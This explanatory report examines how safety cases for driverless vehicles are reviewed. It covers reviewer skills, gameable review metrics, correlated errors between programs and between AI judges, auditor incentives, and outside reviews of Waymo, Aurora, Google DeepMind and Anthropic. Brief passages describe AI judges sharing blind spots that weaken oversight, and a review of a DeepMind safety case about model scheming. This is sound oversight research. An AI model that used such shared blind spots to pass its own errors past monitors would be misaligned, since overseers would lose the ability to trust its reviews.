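A team can have enough hours in total but too few from people with the right skills. If 15 of the 60 changed claims concern machine learning, they need 75 hours from someone who understands it. A team of six with 300 hours in total but only one such expert has 50. Either 5 of the 15 claims go unreviewed or a colleague who specialises in brakes has to review them.

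A review board may lack expertise it needs, as in Koopman's example of one that knows little about machine learning. He suggests that readers look up the technical review board of their favourite robotaxi company and count the members with experience in each of machine learning, software safety and road vehicle safety. He doesn't expect every member to know every field, but says a board with nobody from one of them should "ring alarm bells". Human factors, the study of how people use and misuse equipment, also belongs on the list because driverless taxis rely on remote staff.

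The stopped school bus shows why each field matters, because specialists would ask different questions about it:

- A machine-learning specialist would ask whether the training data included enough buses with their stop arms out, seen from unusual angles and in poor light.
- A software safety engineer would ask whether a change in one part of the program could alter the behaviour of another.
- A human-factors specialist would ask what the remote agent saw on the screen, how the question was worded and how long the agent had to answer it.
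- A vehicle engineer would ask how far the taxi travels before it stops on a wet road with a full load.

The railway agency's definition suggests testing assessors by giving them an old safety case with a known fault and seeing whether they find it. This is a better test of competence than checking that a table has a name next to every field, because a person listed there may have twenty years of experience or only a two-day course. A company should also look for fields with only one name, because a single resignation would leave nobody to review claims in those fields.

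### What reviewers of British road trials are expected to know

Zenzic, which coordinates test sites for self-driving vehicles in the United Kingdom, gives unusually concrete guidance on what a reviewer should know in its *Safety Case Framework* (2021). The guidance is for organisations deciding whether to accept a trial, such as test tracks, insurers, highway authorities and landowners. Zenzic acknowledges that these reviewers may not be experts in the technology. They should carry out a high-level check and accept that a trial can proceed, without certifying that it is safe. The organisation running the trial remains responsible for managing the risks.

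Reviewers can do the checks in the guidance without a computer science degree. They should check that the argument makes sense and has no clear gaps, and that the description of the conditions the vehicle can handle fits the planned route. For example, a developer can't reasonably exclude a horse and rider from those conditions on a public road unless the safety case provides some practical way to respond to one, such as a safety driver who takes over.

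Reviewers can also contribute knowledge that the developer lacks. Zenzic's examples include bus routes, known accident spots, school locations, and the times when children arrive and leave. A council's road-safety officer would know all of these things, which an assessor with a doctorate in neural networks might not. This is a good reason to have a mixed team, and to consult local people even if the developer has plenty of assessors.

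Safety reviews demand much more of reviewers when nobody in the vehicle can take over the controls. Reviewers then have to judge whether the developer has tested enough scenarios to cover all the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and whether the vehicle performed well enough in them. Zenzic expects this to require more specialist knowledge, which reviewers can get by hiring outside experts. Even for these vehicles, Zenzic considers it disproportionate for reviewers to audit every test.

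A light check is reasonable while a safety driver is there to prevent crashes, because the safety case mostly has to show that the driver is alert, well trained and able to take over. It would be a poor model for approving a commercial taxi service, and the guidance covers only research and development trials. The skill a reviewer needs depends on what the safety case relies on. If the company removes the safety driver, a review team that was good enough before may no longer have the skill it needs, even if nobody has left.

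### Better measures, and how people can game them

A company can learn more from its review records than from headcount. The measures below are useful, but someone under pressure can improve all of them without improving the reviews.

| Measure | Warning sign | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changed claims examined | Releases go out with unexamined claims | Skim every claim, or merge several into one |
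| Age of open findings | Serious findings stay open for months | Close a finding and reopen it under a new number |
| Work sent back to developers | Assessors send back almost nothing, or the same faults every time | Send back spelling mistakes, and settle serious faults in private |
| Late reviews | Assessors finish after the release | Record a review as complete before anyone has written it up |
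| Turnover of assessors | Experienced people leave, especially after disputes | Keep people on the list after moving them to other work |
| Control of the budget | Development managers can cut it | Give the team its own budget, but make it pay the developers for test time |
| Access to data | Assessors wait weeks, or receive only summaries | Grant every request, but discourage people from making them |
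| Coverage of skills | Nobody, or only one person, knows a field | Count a short course, or an adviser who never attends |

The share of claims examined is the easiest measure to misread. In the invented company, four assessors who hurry can examine 100% of the changed claims, while four who take the full 5 hours per claim examine only 67%. A manager who looks only at this figure will prefer the hurried team. To prevent this, another assessor could review three randomly chosen claims from scratch each fortnight, which would take 15 hours. If these second reviews keep finding faults that the first ones missed, the assessors are working too fast.

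An average can also hide a serious finding that has been open for a long time. If nine findings are one week old and a tenth is 41 weeks old, the average age is only five weeks. The company should report the oldest serious finding separately, with the name of the person who has to resolve it.

Assessors who send back very little work may be reviewing the work of excellent developers, or they may not understand what they are reading. One way to tell is to check whether they had evidence, before release, of faults that later appeared on the road. A team that had the evidence and missed it probably needs more time or different skills. If the evidence never reached the team, hiring another assessor won't help much.

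Turnover is a noisy measure in a small team, since one departure from a team of six is 17%. The reason for the departure is more informative. If someone resigns because managers kept overruling their findings, the company learns a great deal about its safety reviews, which it would not if they had left to join family abroad.

All of these figures are more trustworthy if the people whose performance they reflect don't compile them. A head of engineering who decides what counts as a late review will probably report very few. Assessors have an interest too, because a long backlog helps them argue for more staff.

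### PlusAI's readiness percentage

PlusAI, which develops driving software for trucks, publishes a single number for how mature and complete its safety case is, which it calls "safety case readiness" (PlusAI, 2025). The number rose from 75% in the second half of 2024 to 86% in the first half of 2025 and 90.1% in the second. In August 2026, the company reported 93.4% for the first half of that year (PlusAI, 2026). It expects to reach 100% in 2027 and aims to do so before its commercial launch.

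The company deserves some credit for reporting the figure every six months and publicly committing to a target it could miss. The figure rose by 3.3 points in the most recent half-year. If it continues at that rate, the remaining 6.6 points will take another year, which fits the planned date.

PlusAI defines the percentage as progress towards completing the engineering evidence. It does not mean that the truck is 93.4% safe, or that there is a 6.6% chance of something going wrong. The missing evidence could concern something as minor as the format of a maintenance log or as serious as the brakes. In its announcements, the company doesn't give a formula or explain whether some claims count for more than others.

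A rise in the percentage is also hard to interpret, because the number of claims can change. If a safety case has 1,000 equally weighted claims and 901 are complete (90.1%), engineers have to complete 33 more to reach 93.4%. If the company also adds 100 claims about driving at night, they have to complete 126 more. In the first half of 2026, PlusAI released software that added night driving and the handling of construction zones. Outsiders can't tell whether this added claims to the safety case or whether it had included them from the start.

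PlusAI's readiness percentage doesn't show who checked the claims in its safety case. On its *Our Commitment to Safety* page, the company defines readiness as the safety case's "completeness, maturity, and evidentiary support" and calls safety the responsibility of every employee, but it doesn't say who may mark a claim as complete. If engineers can mark their own claims complete, 100% will mean only that they have finished writing. PlusAI has put the top three levels of the safety case online, so the public can read the claims but not the evidence for them.

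A measure of this kind would have caught only some of the problems in the Nimrod safety case. BAE left 40% of the hazards open, so an accurate readiness figure would have been 60% at most, which the officials who signed off the safety case would have found hard to overlook. But the safety case's false statement about fire-fighting equipment would have counted as complete and raised the score.

In February PlusAI (2026) announced four ISO certificates, for quality, cybersecurity, functional safety and data security, and described them as "third-party validation" that its system is ready to scale. The certificates concern the company's processes and do not confirm its 90.1% readiness figure, though a reader could easily think they do because the same announcement mentions both. A company with a sound process for reviewing claims can still review some of them badly. By contrast, Waymo (2025)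 names TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, as the auditor of its safety case programme, so outsiders at least know whom to ask about the audit.

PlusAI could make its readiness figure much more useful by also publishing the share of claims that someone other than the author has reviewed and the number that reviewers have sent back. It could also report how many completed claims it reopened after each software release. New software should make some old evidence obsolete, so a readiness figure should sometimes fall. PlusAI's has risen in every report so far. Engineers may have completed new evidence faster than the old evidence expired, but one would see the same pattern if nobody ever reopened a claim.

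## Does independent checking measurably improve safety assessment?

Whether a second reviewer catches flaws that the first one missed depends on how good the reviewers are and how often they overlook the same things. A company can't learn this just by counting its reviewers, their hours and their findings. Researchers have measured this overlap fairly well for computer programs, and one large trial tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. There is much less evidence about safety cases.

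### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose a safety case contains a flaw. One reviewer misses it with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂. The correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0 if the misses are unrelated. If both reviewers miss the same share of flaws, an *r* of 1 means that they miss exactly the same ones. The probability that both miss the flaw is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

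If each reviewer misses 10% of flaws, *p*₁*p*₂ is 1% and the square-root term is 9%. The share of flaws that both reviewers miss is then 1% at *r* = 0, 5.5% at *r* = 0.5 and 10% at *r* = 1, where the second review adds nothing. At *r* = 0.5, each reviewer has a 55% chance of missing a flaw that the other missed, compared with 10% for flaws overall.

A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better choice. Suppose a company already has a reviewer who misses 10% of flaws, and can add either a close colleague of equal skill or an outsider who knows the vehicle less well and misses 30%. With the colleague, at *r* = 0.5, 5.5% of flaws get through. With the outsider, at *r* = 0, only 3% do. The outsider remains the better choice until their miss rate reaches 55%. In practice few companies know *r* for their reviewers, so they have to judge it from what the reviewers share:

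- Data: if the recordings include no school buses on the far side of a five-lane road, neither reviewer can see how the taxi behaves there.
- Training: people who took the same course tend to look for the same hazards.
- Tools: a fault in a simulator can give both reviewers the same false pass.
- Managers: two reviewers who fear the same boss may both notice a problem and both keep quiet about it.

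### Programs that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently of each other. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions and accepting the majority answer. In their calculations, they assumed that the versions would fail independently.

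Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote another 18. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

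Most of the programs were very good, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so we would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. In a million tests, one program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been unrelated, the two would probably never have failed on the same test. Instead, the Irvine program failed on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. For this pair, *r* is about 0.59.

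Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which was false at the program's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They did not blame the instructions, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

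Flaws that are hard to find can raise *r* even between reviewers who have nothing else in common. Suppose 90% of flaws are easy to find, and each reviewer misses 5% of those. The other 10% are hard, and each reviewer misses 55% of those. Overall, each reviewer misses 10% of flaws, as before. Even if they work separately, both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of flaws, more than three times the 1% expected from their average miss rates. Moving a reviewer to another department or company doesn't change this. A reviewer with different expertise might help, if the flaws that are hard for software engineers to find are easy for a bus driver.

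The experiment had clear limits. The programmers were students, the programs had at most 1,004 lines, and all of them solved the same problem. Writing a program also differs from reviewing someone else's argument. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. After advocates of the method attacked the study, Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accuse some critics of misdescribing the experiment. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail.

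Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the main trial, at least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many programs from different tools and in different languages made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

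Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group share.

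AI systems also tend to make the same mistakes when they judge answers, a task closer to safety review than writing programs is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. Such a panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges under a standard formula, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which here is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39). Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, whereas nine independent judges would probably never all have been wrong on the same item.

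Using language models from different companies as judges may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that the errors of judges from different providers are about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. These results matter for safety cases because *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models to review them. If a developer writes its safety case with one model and reviews it with another, the second model may well accept the first one's errors.

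### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Reviewers may also have a reason not to report a problem. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied this in a randomised trial in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

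The audit system had good formal safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements properly. When other engineers measured the pollution again, they found that auditors had falsely reported about 29% of the readings as within the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were.

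The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, and the others got a new one with four changes.

| Change | Old system | Does it concern independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors to plants at random | Plants chose their auditors | Yes: a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one |
| A central pool paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees | Plants negotiated the fee and paid it | Partly: the money no longer came from the plant, but there was also nearly twice as much of it |
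| Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning | Auditors had very little oversight | No: this is monitoring |
| In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | Pay did not depend on accuracy | No: this is a reward for accuracy |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked for plants in both groups reported higher pollution at the plants under the new system, which suggests that the incentives made the difference.

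About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by under three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The 0.21 figure also depends on a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and capping them shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. But Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

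The trial can't show how much of the improvement was due to independence, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. Reports were already more truthful in the first year, before accuracy affected pay, so rewarding accuracy can't explain the whole improvement. Reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the reward began, which suggests that the reward had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat measurements.

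Under the old system, Gujarat's auditors came from separate firms, so they would have looked independent on an organisation chart, but many of them still filed false reports. As with Petra's share options, financial incentives mattered more than who the employer was.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and safety cases differ from pollution audits. Another engineer can show that a pollution auditor was wrong by measuring the same chimney a few days later, but no such measurement can check a claim that a taxi will cause fewer than a certain number of deaths in a billion miles. Gujarat's auditors also mostly had to be willing to take and report a measurement, while an honest reviewer of a safety case can still overlook the flaw. Random assignment is practical when a visit takes a day, but a newly assigned reviewer might need ten weeks to learn how a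 driverless taxi works. Finally, honest reports would achieve less without a regulator that acts on them, and Gujarat's regulator already punished polluters severely, having cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the trial.

The payment reform is probably the easiest part to copy. A regulator could collect fees from all developers and assign assessors from an approved list. Each assessor would stay with the same developer for a few years, so that new assessors don't have to keep relearning the same material. This would remove assessors' fear of losing a client, but not the blind spots they share with the developer.

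### Independent verification of software

Software engineers have studied independent checking more directly, but in very small samples. In the early 1980s, Page's *Methodology Evaluation* compared two projects at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory with two similar earlier ones. The newer projects, which wrote ground software for satellites, each had their requirements and design verified, and their system tested, by a separate team. The team reported all the problems it found but did not fix them.

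The separate team was very good at clearing up the requirements. From the start of coding onwards, the share of all errors that were requirements errors was 84% to 90% smaller than in the earlier projects. Most other measures hardly improved.

| Measure | Earlier projects | Projects with a separate team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
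| Share of errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Share of errors found during maintenance and operation | 3.4% and 5.3% | 5.0% and 6.9% |

The finished software was no more reliable than that of the earlier projects, and it cost about 85% more. The separate team's own work, at 16–18% of the development effort, accounted for only a small part of the increase, but dealing with the team also slowed the developers down. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, a later account of the same study, also concludes that the method improved neither the process nor the product in these cases.

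This is weak evidence against independent checking in general. Page admitted that the laboratory had made many mistakes in its first attempt, and expected the method to be worthwhile in larger projects or where reliability mattered more. The study covered only four projects, so one difficult satellite could change the averages. The checkers also worked for the same contractor as the developers, though in a different part of it, so the study provides little evidence about outside assessors.

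A NASA-funded experiment at Virginia Tech had a much more favourable result. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes how two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one had an independent verification team. That group found errors earlier, needed significantly less time to remove them and produced more robust software. An earlier report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), described the first two effects. Arthur and Nance (2000) report in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* that the group found errors a whole development phase earlier and removed them with half the effort.

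The experiment had only one group on each side, however, so it can't separate the effect of the checkers from the ability of the programmers. Recording hundreds of errors doesn't solve this, because they all come from the same two groups. It is also unclear whether both groups had checkers. The 1998 abstract mentions them in only one group, while Arthur and Nance write that both groups had verification but only one group's was independent. If the other group had no checkers, the result may show the value of extra staff rather than of independence.

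Arthur and Nance openly favour independent verification, and they subtitled their paper on verification without independence "A Recipe for Failure". They cite a 1981 estimate by Radatz that verification beginning with the requirements saves between 92% and 180% of its own cost, but it saved nothing at Page's laboratory. The studies agree most about requirements. Page saw far fewer requirements errors late in development, and Arthur and Nance report that independent checkers found unclear statements before these caused further mistakes. This supports showing assessors the claims in a safety case before the developer has spent a year gathering evidence for them.

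### Studies of safety-case review

Research on how people review safety cases consists mostly of interviews and proposals. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports on 19 practitioners, 16 of whom had prepared assurance cases mainly about safety. (Assurance cases can also cover other properties, such as security.) Some practitioners distinguished thorough interrogation of the argument from reviews that check only spelling, notation or style. According to *LLMs as Judges*, case writers often assume that reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, so reviewers have to search for the argument and evidence, and may settle for checking the presentation.

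One interview participant said the best way to gain confidence was a "big open discussion between several reviewers and the authors". A discussion can expose a weak argument, but holding it too early also raises *r*, because everyone hears the authors' explanation before forming their own view. Reviewers can avoid this by writing down their doubts before they meet. Two of the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did something similar, taking separate branches of the argument and then criticising each other's work (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

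Researchers could test whether independent checking helps by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many in-house and outside reviewers find. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on driverless vehicles. It would need many flaws. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of them. With 20 flaws, the chance that they have no misses in common is 82% if *r*, the correlation between their misses, is 0, and 32% if *r* is 0.5, so finding no shared misses would be only weak evidence that their misses are independent. With 100 flaws, these chances are 37% and 0.3%, so the same result would almost rule out an *r* of 0.5. A single safety case with 100 obvious flaws would not be credible, so researchers would have to spread them over several cases.

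Planted flaws are also limited to those that researchers think of. Researchers can easily delete a test result or misstate a braking distance, but they are less likely to invent a new prediction method that makes a taxi drive away from a stopped school bus, which is the kind of flaw that reviewers most need to find.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers who ran the 1986 experiment, believes that safety cases mislead the people who write and read them. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), after working as an expert consultant to the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In 2014 she summarised them on an engineers' mailing list, in a discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*.

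Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs and to give too little weight to evidence against them. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will naturally collect reasons why it is. Leveson (2014) wrote that this bias leads to incorrect safety cases, and that most published ones she had seen were incorrect. Andrew Rae, who took part in the same discussion, summarised her as also arguing that the regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when it should be their adversary. In terms of the formula, a safety case raises *r* between its author and its reviewer.

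Leveson prefers requiring developers to follow specific processes. In a later message, she argued that this avoids the bias because developers don't select what to tell the regulator. That argument is only partly convincing, because engineers doing a required hazard analysis still decide which hazards to list and how serious they are, and someone who believes the system is safe may well leave out a hazard.

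Peter Ladkin (2014), a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why civil aviation's designated engineering representatives (DERs) don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. DERs are engineers who check compliance on behalf of the US aviation regulator. His challenge is fair, but it assumes that they don't suffer from the bias, which would itself need evidence. Another message on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), accepts that safety cases may lead people to call unsafe systems safe more often than required processes do, but objects to using "confirmation bias" as the explanation. Even if the objection to the term is right, safety cases may still lead to more of these errors.

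Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They reject some other criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work and are worth the cost. This includes the required processes that Leveson prefers, but the lack of evidence for other activities doesn't show that safety cases work. Hobbs (2015) is more pessimistic, and writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce an untainted safety case.

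The Nimrod safety case partly supports Leveson, because the people involved already assumed that the aircraft was safe. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. But Haddon-Cave, after reviewing the accident, proposed reforming safety cases rather than abolishing them. A required process would not have helped either if nobody had read its results.

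The most practical response is to make people look for reasons why the safety argument might be wrong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each such reason. The record states which claim is in doubt, how serious the problem is, who reviewed it, their expertise, and what the developer has done about it. A reader can then see whether someone with different knowledge looked for problems, or only the people who wrote the argument.

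Published safety cases suggest that looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety argument, is not yet a habit. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), researchers searched two decades of papers and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers. Companies may record defeaters privately, so these omissions don't prove that nobody looked for them. But the omissions fit Leveson's description and should concern defenders of safety cases.

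A record of doubts can suffer from the same bias. An engineer who has to list ten defeaters may choose ten that are easy to answer. It would help to have someone else write the list before reading the argument, and to reward them for doubts that lead to a change in the vehicle.

### The missing study of vehicle developers

No published study appears to relate the size or independence of a vehicle developer's safety team to the quality of its safety case. Such a study would be hard to do because developers rarely disclose how many people review their claims, and most safety cases are confidential. The field also has no agreed measure of a safety case's quality and too few developers for a convincing statistical comparison. Even if the companies with the largest safety teams had the best safety cases, the reason might be that they also had more money, better engineers or more miles of test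 data. Accident investigations can't establish the relationship either, because they leave out companies where nothing went wrong.

A single developer could use reviews it already carries out to estimate how many flaws they miss. Suppose an in-house reviewer finds 30 flaws in a safety case and an outside assessor, working separately, finds 20, including 15 of the same ones. The in-house reviewer has found 75% of the flaws the assessor found. If the in-house reviewer also found 75% of all the flaws, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 in total. The two have found 35 between them, so about five remain undetected.

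This estimate assumes that *r* is 0. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, more than five remain, and the developer will overestimate how good its safety case is. The developer can check later by counting the flaws that turn up on the road or in further tests. If it finds 15 instead of the expected five, its reviewers probably share blind spots, and its next assessor should come from a different background.

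## What do outside reviews of safety cases show?

Since 2025 several developers have let outsiders review their safety cases or similar documents. The best-known reviews of driverless vehicles were favourable, but the companies announced little more than the verdict and listed no faults. The reviews of AI developers are much more critical, and those reviewers published their reasoning. Because the two groups disclosed such different amounts, the contrast doesn't show that vehicle developers write better safety cases.

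The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and reviewed the safety framework of Gatik, a driverless-truck company. Edge Case, an American safety-engineering firm, reviewed the safety case for Aurora's driverless trucks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six researchers reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for one of its AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. These reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases.

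| Developer and reviewer | Who chose the reviewer | What the reviewer could see | What the public can read | Did a release depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, TÜV SÜD (2025) | Waymo | Policy documents, staff, the remote-assistance operation | Waymo's summary | No sign of it: the taxis were already in service |
| Aurora, Edge Case (2026) | Aurora | The whole structure and a sample of claims, with broad access to systems and staff | The companies' announcement | No sign of it: the trucks were already running |
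| Google DeepMind, six researchers (April 2026) | The reviewers themselves | Published documents | The full review | No: it came ten months after the model's documentation |
| Anthropic, METR (October 2026) | Anthropic | The internal version of a risk report | The review, without redactions | No sign of it: the models already existed |
| Anthropic, METR (November 2026) | Anthropic | Extensive internal data, staff | The review, with redactions | No sign of it, for the same reason |

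According to Buhl and colleagues, review normally comes before the decision that a safety case is meant to inform, but none of these five reviews clearly followed that order. Reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

### Process, argument and performance

A process audit checks how a company writes and updates its safety case. An argument review checks whether the evidence supports the claims, and a performance test checks what the vehicle does. In the school-bus example, a process auditor would ask whether someone re-examines the relevant claims after each software release. An argument reviewer would ask whether the tests include a bus on the far side of a five-lane road. A performance tester would park a bus there and send a taxi past it.

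TÜV SÜD carried out a process audit of Waymo's safety case programme. According to Waymo's November 2025 account, the auditors read its policies on how staff create claims, find evidence and manage the safety case, and interviewed employees to check that they applied those policies. TÜV SÜD concluded that the programme followed all the guidance in a best practice from AVSC, an industry consortium, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. It also audited the remote-assistance programme and spent several days watching the operation.

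The audits took several months, so they probably overlapped with the school-bus defect. Waymo announced the favourable result only weeks before it decided on the recall. The remote agent in Austin gave the wrong answer about two months after Waymo announced that its remote-assistance practices had passed.

Neither event proves the auditors made a mistake. A process auditor might even count the recall in Waymo's favour, because the company's own monitoring had detected the fault. But anyone who took the audit as evidence that the taxis dealt safely with school buses would have been wrong.

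In February 2026, while NHTSA and the NTSB were both investigating Waymo, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, submitted written testimony to the US Senate. He wrote that Waymo's cars had ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers covering the same distance in the same conditions, and that independent auditors had recently audited its safety efforts, according to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026). Waymo did not say in its description of the audit that the auditors had checked the crash figures, though a senator could reasonably have assumed they had.

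In an earlier review in 2024, TÜV SÜD assessed how Waymo works with police officers and other emergency responders. The review included closed-course tests in which the cars had to recognise officers' instructions and handle an active accident scene, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). These tests provide evidence about the cars' performance, but only in the situations the testers staged.

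Approval for meeting a best practice also means less if the developer helped shape it. When Waymo (2024) announced the emergency-responder review, it quoted Francesca Favarò, its head of safety best practices, as saying that the company had spent years "informing industry best practices". This is not improper, since developers know the subject well, but a company should find it fairly easy to meet guidance that reflects its own methods.

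Lampinen reports that Gatik had TÜV SÜD review its Safety Assessment Framework. Such a framework is a method for judging safety, so a favourable review shows at most that the method is reasonable.

### A sample of Aurora's claims

Edge Case reviewed Aurora's safety argument and how the company maintains it. Aurora hired the firm in the first quarter of 2026, and the review took three months. Edge Case examined the whole safety case's structure and the evidence for a sample of its claims, comparing them with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and safety elements published by NHTSA, among others. Edge Case itself chose what to examine, which matters because a developer could otherwise offer only its best work.

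In June 2026 Edge Case announced that Aurora's safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". A safety case can be all of these and still contain a false claim. Edge Case also made a much stronger statement, that it had confirmed that Aurora's safety claims "are backed by hard facts". But it can have confirmed this only for the claims it sampled, and in the announcement it didn't state how many claims it sampled.

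The chance that a reviewer misses inadequate evidence depends heavily on how many claims they sample. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims, and 20 of them have inadequate evidence. A reviewer who examines 50 claims at random has a 35% chance of missing all 20, while one who examines 200 has about a 1% chance. But if only one claim has inadequate evidence, the reviewer who examines 200 still has an 80% chance of missing it, and a single bad claim about the brakes could be enough to cause a crash.

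Experienced reviewers can improve on these odds by starting with the claims that look most doubtful or most dangerous. It is unclear whether Edge Case did this. The trade-press article *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* calls the sample "representative". Such a sample helps reviewers estimate how many claims are bad, but reviewers looking for the worst ones should deliberately choose an unrepresentative sample.

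The announcement lists no faults. Edge Case may have found none, or Aurora may have corrected them before the review ended. A safety case for a driverless truck is large, so it would be surprising if three months of examination found nothing worth changing. A list of what Aurora had changed would have made the verdict more convincing.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. The companies disclosed this and stated that Urmson does not help select specific projects, or review or influence the content of reports. If so, that rules out the most direct kinds of interference. But a board normally appoints the company's chief executive and can dismiss them, so Edge Case's chief executive, Nathan Parker, presumably answers to a board that includes the head of the company under review.

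Some recent criteria for reviewers of AI companies are stricter than those for vehicles. Anthropic's outside evaluators should not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that "embedded" evaluators, who work inside an AI company, should have no other significant commercial business with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The table applies both sets of criteria, and those of UL 4600 and Koopman, to Edge Case's review.

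| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600: disclose conflicts of interest | Met for the board seat | The announcement mentions it |
| UL 4600: sufficiently separate management | Doubtful | Urmson runs Aurora and helps to govern Edge Case |
| UL 4600: accredited independence | Unknown | The announcement mentions no accreditation |
| Koopman: no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer | Doubtful | Edge Case has a client to keep, and that client's chief executive is on its board |
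| Anthropic's evaluators: no shares or funding | Fails on funding | Aurora hired Edge Case |
| Open letter: no other significant business | Unknown | The announcement doesn't cover other work for Aurora |

None of this shows that Edge Case was lenient, but it does mean that outsiders have to trust the two companies' statement about Urmson, and both companies benefit if people believe it. To avoid this, Urmson could have left the board before the review began, or Aurora could have hired a firm without this connection. Few firms have the necessary expertise, but TÜV SÜD's work for Gatik suggests that Aurora had at least one alternative.

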